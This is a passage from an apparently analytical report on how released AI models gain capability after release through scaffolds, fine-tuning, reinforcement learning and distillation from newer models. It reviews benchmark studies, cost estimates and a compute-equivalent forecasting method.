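The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results, covers more models and tasks. In August 2026, Gundlach and colleagues used its data on 18 models to compare a general-purpose scaffold with others, most of them specialised for one benchmark. Most of the specialised scaffolds improved accuracy, though some did so by using many more tokens. In the most extreme cases, switching scaffolds cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy about 100-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress in models cuts costs about tenfold a year, so such a switch would reduce costs about as much as two years of that progress.

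A scaffold's effect often depended on the model. On GAIA, a specialised research scaffold helped some models and hurt others. If one model beat another there with the general-purpose scaffold, it had only about a 58% chance of also doing so with the specialised one. By contrast, on ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code made every model cheaper to run and more accurate.

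These results show that the choice of scaffold can matter a great deal, but not whether it matters more for stronger models. Gundlach and colleagues say the leaderboard has too little data over time to measure how scaffolds have improved. They suspect scaffolds help expensive models more than cheap ones, but acknowledge they can't show this either. The specialised scaffolds may also fit their benchmarks so closely that the gains wouldn't carry over to other work.

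One possible reason scaffold effects differ between models is that developers can train a model and its scaffold together. Anthropic, for example, could run reinforcement learning with Claude working inside Claude Code, so that the model learns to work with the software's tools and instructions, and then adjust the software to suit the model. Outsiders can adapt their scaffolds to Claude but can't retrain Claude to suit them. Gundlach and colleagues present this as speculation, though they note that Claude models performed exceptionally well with Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research.

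Li and colleagues give the same explanation for the strong results of DeepSeek's scaffold and Codex. METR's results fit it less well, since neither Claude Code nor Codex had an advantage. But METR used the general version of GPT-5 and thought GPT-5-Codex, the version specialised for programming, might do much better in Codex.

If a developer trains a new model jointly with its own scaffold, a custom scaffold has to improve on a stronger baseline. Its advantage may disappear even if scaffolds in general matter as much as ever. The model would have learned to use one particular scaffold, and might do badly without it.

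If a model and its scaffold are trained together and work well only as a pair, someone who steals only the weights or only the scaffold gains less. Gundlach and colleagues mention that Claude Code's scaffold leaked by accident in March 2026. With an open-weight model, outsiders who can afford it can do the joint training themselves, as Cursor did when it trained Kimi K2.5 in its own scaffold.

### Why the results differ

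Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline and budget. ScienceFlow's developers reported medals on 70.2% of all 75 MLE-bench tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview. Li and colleagues give 33.3% for the same model in DeepSeek's own scaffold, which would make ScienceFlow's gain 37 points. In their smaller test of 16 tasks, the gain was only 8 points. ScienceFlow's developers allowed 24 hours and up to two GPUs, while DeepSeek's scaffold had six hours and one GPU. In the smaller test, Li and colleagues also disabled any task-specific knowledge built into the custom scaffolds. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences from the effect of ScienceFlow's structure.

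The kind of task also matters, both because some tasks are easier to divide and because some are usually done with a person supervising. Programmers usually supervise Claude Code and Codex and answer their questions, but METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work, though there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway. Both tools might have done better with a person to correct them.

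None of these studies isolates the effect of model size. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and the models may also differ in training. The two DeepSeek models are different versions, so further training may explain the stronger one's better results in its own scaffold. Besides using the controls described earlier, a cleaner test would give every scaffold the same tools and include a bare loop. This would show whether the total gain from scaffolding changes or only the advantage of one scaffold over another.

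The studies also don't measure gains after release, because they don't follow a fixed set of weights as new scaffolds appear. METR tried this on a small scale with GPT-4 in 2024.

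## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning across model sizes

Unlike prompts and scaffolds, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a model's weights, so anyone who has the trained model also has the improvement, without a special prompt or extra software. The evidence on how gains change with model size is also clearer than it is for scaffolds. In most experiments so far, larger and longer-pretrained models have gained more from this training, at least when each model gets one attempt per task. When models get many attempts, the gain can disappear, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones easier to reach.

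### How the training works

In ordinary fine-tuning, someone collects good answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make each token of those answers more likely. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks requires only problems and a way to grade the model's answers. One widely used method, GRPO, repeats four steps.

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, often eight.
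2. A program scores each attempt, usually 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

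If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.7 and each failure has an advantage of −0.6. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

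1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

This chance is 99% if the model solves the problem half the time, 25% if it solves it 3.5% of the time, and 2% if it solves it 0.3% of the time. A model therefore learns most from problems it can already solve sometimes.

### The starting success rate

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much the starting rate matters. They trained four open models to produce a film quotation about a box of chocolates, rewarding only the exact words. The table shows how often each model produced the quotation in 10,000 samples.

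| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |

Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four models, never produced the quotation, so reinforcement learning had no success to reinforce. After the same model was fine-tuned until it produced the quotation 43% of the time, reinforcement learning raised the rate to 100%, so lack of capacity wasn't the obstacle.

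Reinforcement learning can also be hard to start on agent tasks when the model almost never succeeds. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency in which an agent looks up flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary. A plan succeeds only if it satisfies every constraint, including the budget and common sense. The starting models almost never succeeded, so the team first fine-tuned them on 1,198 successful examples from a much larger DeepSeek model. This raised the success rate enough to begin reinforcement learning.

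### Gains by model size

Wu and colleagues ran this procedure on models of three sizes. The last column of the table gives the best result among four ways of rewarding the agent.

| Parameters | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.0% | 6.9% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 0.0% | 12.2% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 0.1% | 19.7% | 62.8% |

Reinforcement learning raised the smallest model's success rate by 28 points and the largest model's by 43. It multiplied the odds of success by about 7 at all three sizes, and the larger models gained more points because they started from a higher rate. A single reward that gave partial credit for each constraint multiplied the odds by 6.4 to 6.9, so the result doesn't depend on choosing the best reward for each size.

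On travel planning, the smaller models did best with a reward that gave partial credit at first and later counted only complete success, while the 7-billion-parameter model did best with partial credit throughout. A recipe tuned on one model size may therefore understate the gain at another, as with prompts and scaffolds. The reward that worked best for the 7-billion-parameter model also lowered its average on seven question-answering benchmarks, from 41.9% after fine-tuning to 36.7%.

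A wider range of sizes comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 500 others. They found that the failure rate L falls with the compute C spent on reinforcement learning according to

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

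where N is the number of parameters and E(N) sets the starting level for each size. The coefficient k(N) measures how efficiently a model learns, and it follows

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

As models grow, k approaches an upper limit, K_max, and it reaches half that limit at size N₀. In one fit for the base models, K_max is 0.135 and N₀ is 13.1 billion parameters. The table shows what these values imply and the scores the models reached after training.

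| Parameters | k | Fall in failures for each tenfold increase in compute | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% | 54% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% | 61% |
| upper limit | 0.135 | 27% | none |

The larger models learned much faster, but most of that advantage was already present at 32 billion parameters. When compute was limited, the 32-billion-parameter model even outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one, because it could complete more training steps with the same compute. Despite this levelling off, each tenfold increase in compute would still remove about a quarter of the remaining failures at any size above 72 billion parameters, according to the formula.

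When Tan and colleagues fitted the formula only to models of up to 32 billion parameters, it closely predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. The formula's constants are less certain, with K_max ranging from 0.128 to 0.163 and N₀ from 11.5 to 28.3 billion across the Qwen fits. Four Llama 3 models followed the same formula, but with K_max between 0.074 and 0.091, which corresponds to a fall in failures of at most 16% to 19%. The choice of model family can therefore matter as much as a large difference in size.

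The gains were also mostly limited to mathematics. Scores on programming and science barely changed, and some of the larger models got worse on logic puzzles. Tan and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models, the design of many current frontier systems, and extending their curve to models with a trillion parameters would be risky.

None of this shows whether size itself helps or whether larger models start out better. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) could separate the two in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* because they pretrained their own models, which ranged from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on records of human chess games. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

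The model's error in predicting human moves at the end of pretraining was a good predictor of its puzzle score after reinforcement learning. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute also added more points after longer pretraining, with the gain rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of pretraining data. The team found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Since the model's size never changed, the larger gains must have come from the extra pretraining.

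Shen and colleagues also calculated how best to divide a fixed budget between the two stages. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% of a small budget to 32% of a large one. These models are tiny, but the result suggests one reason for developers to spend a larger share on post-training as budgets grow.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers far more models but controls for much less. It uses the scores of several thousand open models on six benchmarks to compare base models with the best post-trained version that anyone had built from each. The post-trained versions scored much higher on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and on the hardest problems in MATH. The gains were much smaller on the other four benchmarks, which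 test knowledge, science questions and reasoning in language. This pattern held across the whole range of pretraining compute.

The comparison probably understates how much large models can gain. The leaderboard behind much of the data included more than 600 variants of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 but only a few dozen of the 70-billion-parameter version, and the best of 600 attempts tends to beat the best of a few dozen. The newer models whose mathematics scores exceeded the earlier limit were mainly those with a lot of pretraining compute.

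Developers can pretrain a small model on a great deal of text, which may be why models with 13 billion parameters also improved so much. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best of these could score 94% on the hardest MATH problems by the end of the period their data covers, up from 3% at the start. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the estimated score rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Post-training seems to do little to make up for facts that a model didn't learn in pretraining.

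Cursor's training of Kimi K2.5 is the best example so far at about a trillion parameters. The model's gain on Terminal-Bench shows that reinforcement learning still helps at that size, but it doesn't show whether a smaller model would have gained more or less from the same run.

### Added ability or easier access

All these scores count single attempts. To find out whether a model could already solve a problem before training, researchers let it try many times. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts and c of them succeed, the standard estimate is

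pass@k = 1 − (number of ways to choose k failures) / (number of ways to choose any k attempts)

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 2 are correct. There are 120 ways to choose 3 of the 10 attempts, and 56 of these contain only failures. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%, while pass@1 is 20%.

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. After reinforcement learning, the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%. But the trained model's pass@k stays at 50% however many attempts it gets, while the base model's reaches 52% with 7 attempts and 99.9% with 64.

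In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported such a pattern in real models. According to Clay and colleagues' summary, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given few attempts, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mainly made models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce.

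*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school math problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model could already solve each one at least once in 64 attempts, and its average success rate on a single sampled attempt was 23.5%.

Training may be unnecessary in some cases. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that setting the first two tokens of the answer raised the base model Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning.

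Clay and colleagues also confirmed an odd earlier finding that random rewards can improve a Qwen model specialised for mathematics, in this case when it was trained on a narrow set of mathematics problems. Their explanation is that training on a few problems with random rewards reinforces a model's usual answers, which for this model were often right. The same kind of training reduced an OLMo 3 model's score on grade-school problems from 86% to about 32%. Much of the research on reinforcement learning uses Qwen models, so some of the reported gains may reflect what these models had already learned.

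Still, pass@k can overstate a base model's ability. A benchmark that checks only the final number gives full credit for a correct answer reached by a lucky guess or faulty reasoning, and a model with 64 attempts has many chances to guess correctly.

The replies to Yue and colleagues mostly examine training that gives more feedback than a right-or-wrong mark. Clay and colleagues took one competition problem that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved in about 5 of 128 attempts (3.9%). Rewarding only correct answers raised the rate to 10%, but giving partial credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92%. They present this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new behaviour, but the model could already solve the problem occasionally. The team also wrote the five steps for this one problem and tested the model on the same problem. In the quotation experiment, partial credit raised Qwen3-1.7B's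 final rate from 10% to 49% but left Qwen3-8B at zero.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes another way around the problem of every attempt failing. The method uses many attempts to find examples at the edge of the model's ability, then adds a little guidance from a teacher on a few of them so that some attempts succeed. This improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning. The training seems to extend what the model can solve, though part of the new ability comes from the teacher.

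Tool use may also differ from pure mathematics. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents 64 attempts at each task. In one category of tool-use tasks, the agent trained with reinforcement learning solved 81% at least once, compared with 77% for the base agent. It solved five tasks that the base agent did not and failed one that the base agent solved, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On mathematics, which was not part of the training, both agents solved 84 problems.

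The chess experiments show in the most detail what changes inside a model. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made, but it also reinforced wrong moves. This may explain why Shen and colleagues found steady gains in pass@1, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in their larger models and sometimes fell slightly.

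### The sharpening tax

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extended the dispute to agents. It compared 14 open base models of 3 to 35 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on three tool-use benchmarks. Base models aren't specifically trained to call tools, so the study ran them in a light scaffold with a simple prompt and a lenient parser for their tool calls.

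On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the post-trained version of Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 solved 56% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while the base model solved over 85%. The next table shows how the results changed on individual tasks.

| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
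| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training made the model reliable on a quarter of the tasks, but it could no longer do many others. This is close to the invented example with 50% and 10%, except that the model still succeeded on some tasks only some of the time.

To summarise the effect in one number, Oh and colleagues measure how much a model benefits from retries. For a budget of K attempts, they take the average of

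(pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1)

over every k from 1 to K − 1. The sharpening tax is the base model's value minus the post-trained model's. With 128 attempts, it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

A positive tax doesn't always mean that the model has lost the ability to solve something. If a post-trained model solves 90% of tasks at the first attempt and no more with retries, while the base model climbs from 10% to 80%, the tax is positive because the base model gains more from retries. But the post-trained model is still better at any number of attempts. The direct comparisons of pass@k are better evidence of loss, and in most of these the base model did overtake the post-trained one.

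The team also switched off the post-trained models' built-in reasoning for the main comparison, which may have put them at a disadvantage. A smaller experiment avoids this problem by training a single model for one task. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, ordinary reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model's pass@1 from 21% to 47% but reduced its pass@128 from 77% to 55%. When Oh and colleagues varied how random the model's attempts were during training, with more randomness on problems it kept failing, pass@1 rose to 61% and pass@128 fell only to 70%. Much of the loss therefore comes from the training method and can be avoided. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, similarly found that image generators' gains from reinforcement learning could persist, shrink or reverse with more samples, depending on the task.

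On WebShop, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 base model overtook its post-trained version after about 3 attempts, while the 4-billion-parameter base model still hadn't done so after 128. Oh and colleagues found a similar trend in other model families. The same post-training can therefore look more valuable in a large model than in a small one when each model gets one attempt, but harmful to the large model when it gets ten.

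### What the dispute implies for larger models

If reinforcement learning mainly makes existing ability easier to reach, the gain depends on how much a model can do occasionally but not reliably. Larger base models can do more things occasionally, so the gain should persist until they can do those things reliably without the training. Pass@k at a large k would then give a rough ceiling on what the training could achieve, and a tester could estimate that ceiling without doing the training.

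If the training adds ability, sampling from the base model gives no such ceiling. The gain would depend more on how much a developer spends, how many suitable tasks it has, and how much information each reward carries. A stronger base model would still help, as in the chess experiments, but developers could keep improving the same base model as long as they had harder tasks to train it on.

For short problems with a single answer, the evidence mostly favours the view that the base model already had the ability. On long tasks, there is less difference between improving an existing ability and adding a new one. If a task has five steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will complete the task about once in 100,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 90% per step, it will succeed 59% of the time. The model could already do each step, but training has made the whole task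 likely to succeed when it was practically impossible before. This may be part of what Epoch AI means when it argues that more reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they previously couldn't do with any amount of computation at the time of use.

Making many attempts also helps only if someone can recognise a successful one and the failures do no harm. A mathematician with a proof checker can try 128 times and may prefer the base model. An agent that spends money or sends messages often gets one chance, so its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) matters more.

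### What frontier post-training costs

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues could still say that most enhancements took little compute. Most language models then used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In late 2024, developers learned to train models to reason at length, which made it worthwhile to use much more compute for post-training.

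In the article's example, which uses rounded costs, a developer might once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the developer could get similar performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate and notes that it varies by benchmark.

GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because each extra unit of compute achieved more in post-training. OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have needed more experiments and suitable training tasks than it had time for.

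Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would catch up in eight months if pretraining stayed the same. Epoch AI therefore expected the rapid growth to end within little more than a year. By January 2026, SemiAnalysis was reporting that the leading laboratories had made reinforcement learning their main target for additional compute. Some developers now go well beyond the 1% ratio. DeepSeek's post-training budget was more than 10% of its pretraining cost, and Cursor's post-training run used about three times the compute of its base model.

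These figures may understate the expense. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses chips less fully than pretraining does. Epoch AI's cost estimates assume that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's maximum speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of these ranges, each calculation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning. Developers also have to build the tasks and pay for failed experiments. "Cheap enhancement" is therefore no longer a good description of how the leading laboratories improve their models.

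Reproducing part of the result can still take little compute, because someone who copies a method doesn't have to discover it. Wu and colleagues' 1,198 examples contain about 12 million tokens. Their reinforcement learning made five passes through 1,000 travel requests, with eight attempts at each request per pass, for a total of 40,000 attempts. If each attempt was about as long as one of the examples, the total was roughly 400 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions that developers now use in pretraining. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 63% on a benchmark where Kimi K2.5 scored below 15%.

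Such training also doesn't require a huge collection of problems. Tan and colleagues could repeat a smaller set of mathematics problems up to 25 times with no significant loss in performance, although 100 repetitions caused overfitting. The savings are limited, since copying the DeepSeek model's examples took Wu and colleagues' largest model only to 20%, and the rest of its improvement came from its own practice. A model specialized in a narrow task is also much easier to make than a general system like GPT-5. But a released model's users may need only one skill, and they can train for it with examples from a stronger model developed after the weights were released.

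## Whether a released model will keep improving

The argument that a released model will become more capable over time has four premises:

1. Researchers will find new enhancements after the release.
2. The new enhancements will work on the old weights.
3. They will add much to what the model could already do when it came out.
4. Someone with the means will apply them.

All of these are matters of degree, and they can hold for one ability but not for another. A model could become much better at programming after its release but hardly better at biology.

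### New methods and new models

New methods for improving trained models have appeared steadily so far. Lifland and colleagues list 19 published between May 2020 and October 2023, from few-shot prompting to elaborate scaffolds. Training models to reason at length came about a year later and probably matters more than most of those 19.

Estimates of overall progress in AI software mostly concern new models, so they support the argument less than they seem to. Epoch AI finds that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. MIRI's post gives an estimate of about 20-fold in a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A developer training a new network can use every improvement in architecture, optimizers and pretraining data, but only some of these can be applied to a network that has already finished pretraining. If most of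 the progress comes from better data, as Epoch AI suspects, the share that can be applied to a released model depends on how much of that data is useful for further training.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

The most direct way to measure how much later work adds is to hold one base model fixed and try to improve it. METR did this with GPT-4 and published the results in March 2024. It tested the base model, OpenAI's March 2023 release and the June 2023 update. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different base.

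The test had 195 tasks in 12 families, such as repairing a server, building a simple web service, estimating unknown quantities and answering questions using a browser. Agents could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point their success rates had levelled off.

METR began with a simple scaffold that let the model run commands and Python code. It then made three sets of changes, which roughly tracked a year of its own scaffold work. First, it switched to OpenAI's chat format, with built-in support for tools. Second, it added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. Third, it had the model propose eight actions at each step and had a copy of the model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, choose among them.

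| GPT-4 version | Scaffold | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Simple | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 update | Simple | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 update | METR's best | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training multiplied the odds of success by about 8, and METR's improvements multiplied them by about 1.4. METR's gain was not statistically significant. Assuming the two scores are independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did worse than METR's simple scaffold.

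METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it competently for agent work. This is evidence against the premise that later methods will add much. The rise from 5% to 30% is only weak evidence for that premise, because it is measured from the base model rather than the released version and so includes some post-training that OpenAI did before the launch.

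The experiment could be wrong in either direction. METR chose tasks it expected to be suitably difficult, and for some task families it checked that a similar agent had succeeded at least once. This may have exaggerated the differences between agents. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so 5% is probably too low.

On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered training on examples but not reinforcement learning. METR also left many obvious techniques untried and didn't select its tasks for being dangerous. Dangerous tasks may have more room for easy improvement, since OpenAI had less reason to train for them.

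### What reasoning training added

METR was right to expect "substantial headroom to remain". About six months later, OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1. If SemiAnalysis is correct that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o's base, post-training kept improving on one base model for a year and a half. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, but DeepSeek published the weights for a similar case.

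*DeepSeek-R1* describes an experiment called R1-Zero, in which DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, without showing it any worked solutions. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over its answers raised the score to 86.7%.

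The right starting point for a release decision is again the post-trained model already in use, not the base model. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary post-trained version, scored 39.2%, and DeepSeek-R1, which combined reinforcement learning with fine-tuning, scored 79.8%. That is a gain of 41 points, compared with 64 over the base model. It is still very large, and it came within about a month of V3's release. Testing V3 with better prompts and scaffolds would probably not have revealed most of it, although o1 had already shown that this kind of training worked.

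### Three base models that kept improving

DeepSeek continued to post-train the same base and released an update, R1-0528, in May 2025. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, followed GLM-5 with GLM-5.1 in 2026. Z.ai lists both at 744 billion parameters, so they likely share a base, but it has published no technical report on GLM-5.1 that would confirm this.

The scores in the table come from DeepSeek's model page, Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.1*, and the R1 paper, which gives V3's score. HMMT is a harder mathematics competition than AIME. In CyberGym, an agent tries to reproduce known security flaws in real software. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult academic questions.

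| Models | Benchmark | Earlier model | Later model | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% | 6.1 |
| R1 to R1-0528 | AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 91.4% | 2.7 |
| R1 to R1-0528 | HMMT 2025 | 41.7% | 79.4% | 5.4 |
| R1 to R1-0528 | SWE-bench Verified | 49.2% | 57.6% | 1.4 |
| GLM-5 to GLM-5.1 | CyberGym | 48.3% | 68.7% | 2.3 |
| GLM-5 to GLM-5.1 | Terminal-Bench | 56.2% | 63.5% | 1.4 |
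| GLM-5 to GLM-5.1 | Humanity's Last Exam | 30.5% | 31.0% | 1.0 |
| GLM-5 to GLM-5.1 | GPQA Diamond | 86.0% | 86.2% | 1.0 |

Part of R1-0528's improvement comes from longer answers. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1 0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3*, R1-0528 averaged 23,000 tokens per AIME question, compared with 12,000 for R1. The HMMT result may also be too favourable. The competition took place in February 2025, after R1 came out but before the update, so only the updated model could have trained on the published problems.

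GLM-5.1 improved mainly on long agent tasks, which were the aim of Z.ai's update. Its largest gain in the table is on the hacking benchmark. It made no progress on Humanity's Last Exam, although it still had room to improve, since it fails more than two-thirds of the questions. Someone who had tracked only science questions would have concluded that the model had stopped improving.

The gain also depends on the scaffold. On Terminal-Bench, the update added 7 points in the benchmark's own scaffold but 13 in Claude Code. *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* reports that a later version scored 81.0% on a revised Terminal-Bench, compared with 62.0% for GLM-5.1. But Z.ai also changed the model's architecture for that version, so not all of that gain came from methods that leave the original network intact.

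Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5 is the clearest case of an outsider improving a released model. According to Digital Applied (2026), Cursor released Composer 2.5, a stronger model, 60 days after Composer 2, having trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush explains that Cursor continued pretraining on code-heavy data before reinforcement learning, and found that lower pretraining loss led to better results after reinforcement learning. Outsiders can therefore also add knowledge that a released model lacks, if they can pay for the training.

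These cases leave little doubt that new methods can work on existing weights and add a lot to a released version, but they don't show how often this happens. All the scores come from companies reporting on their own products, and companies choose to keep training models that respond well. Most of the improvements also came within months of the original release, so there is much less evidence about what the best current methods could do for a model from 2023.

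### Newer models as teachers

An old model can also learn from a newer one. The newer model writes solutions to many problems, someone may filter out the wrong ones, and the old model trains on the rest until it produces similar solutions. Unlike reinforcement learning, this can work even on problems the old model never solves.

DeepSeek used R1-0528's reasoning to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a small base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba had already post-trained the same model, so the two versions differ mainly in their post-training. According to a university guide to *DeepSeek-R1*, Alibaba's version scored 76.0% on AIME 2024 and DeepSeek's scored 86.0%. On AIME 2025, the scores were 67.3% and 76.3%. But DeepSeek's version scored slightly lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, at 61.1% to Alibaba's 62.0%.

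The small 8-billion-parameter model also outperformed the original R1 on both AIME tests only four months after R1's release, even though R1 is more than 80 times as large. Someone who assessed only the small base model could hardly have predicted this, since much of the improvement came from a teacher model that didn't exist yet.

Qwen3 was a recent model at the time, so this isn't a test on old weights. Wu and colleagues' travel-planning agents are closer to one, since they combined Qwen2.5 models from 2024 with examples from a newer DeepSeek model.

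Lifland and colleagues estimated that learning from a teacher gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 10, at 2.5% of the original training cost, but they gave it no weight in their forecast because it requires a substantially bigger model. That makes sense for the world's most capable model, which has no better model to learn from, but less sense for one that has been public for two years, because several better models usually exist by then.

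### Who will do the work

A new prompt or scaffold costs almost nothing to try, but R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts required a large cluster of chips and people who knew how to run it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) accounted for this difference by considering only techniques available to "a moderately resourced group", excluding those that need a lot of custom infrastructure or confidential information.

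That restriction is reasonable for a hosted model, but it can mislead for an open-weight one. A moderately resourced group couldn't have carried out DeepSeek's training run, but it can use the result because DeepSeek published the weights. It takes only one well-funded organisation to improve a model and release the new version, and that organisation need not intend any harm.

Improved versions don't always become public. Cursor offers Composer 2.5 only through its own software, so people who download Kimi K2.5 don't benefit from Cursor's training. Companies will also probably stop investing heavily in a base model once a better one is available. Cursor, for example, is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Further improvement to the older model would then have to come from cheaper sources, such as new scaffolds, examples from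 newer models and narrow fine-tuning by people who want a particular skill.

### Forecasting the rate

Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate how quickly enhancements accumulate. They distinguish three trends that are easy to confuse:

- A fixed model improves as people develop new enhancements for it.
- New models improve while the set of enhancements stays the same.
- Models and enhancements improve together, which is the progress that people actually see.

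A release decision depends on how much a fixed model will improve after release as new enhancements are developed. The forecast expresses this improvement as the total compute-equivalent gain from all the later enhancements, meaning the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount.

Enhancements often overlap, so multiplying their full gains would overstate the total. Within each category, Lifland and colleagues reduce a new method's gain by raising it to a power between 0 and 1. For example, they put Toolformer's gain on an average task at 7. Two earlier tool-using methods already had a combined gain of 9, and Toolformer does some of the same things, so they raise 7 to the power 0.3. This gives 1.8, which raises the total for tools from 9 to 16.

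They combine the five categories in a similar way. The category with the largest gain counts in full. They raise the next largest to the power 0.6, the one after that to 0.6², and so on:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

| Category | Gain on its own | Power | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for fine-tuning | 169 | 1 | 169 |
| Choosing among solutions | 161 | 0.6 | 21 |
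| Prompting | 45 | 0.36 | 3.9 |
| Scaffolds | 44 | 0.216 | 2.3 |
| Tools | 16 | 0.13 | 1.4 |

The contributions multiply to about 45,000. If the categories didn't overlap at all, the total would be about 860 million.

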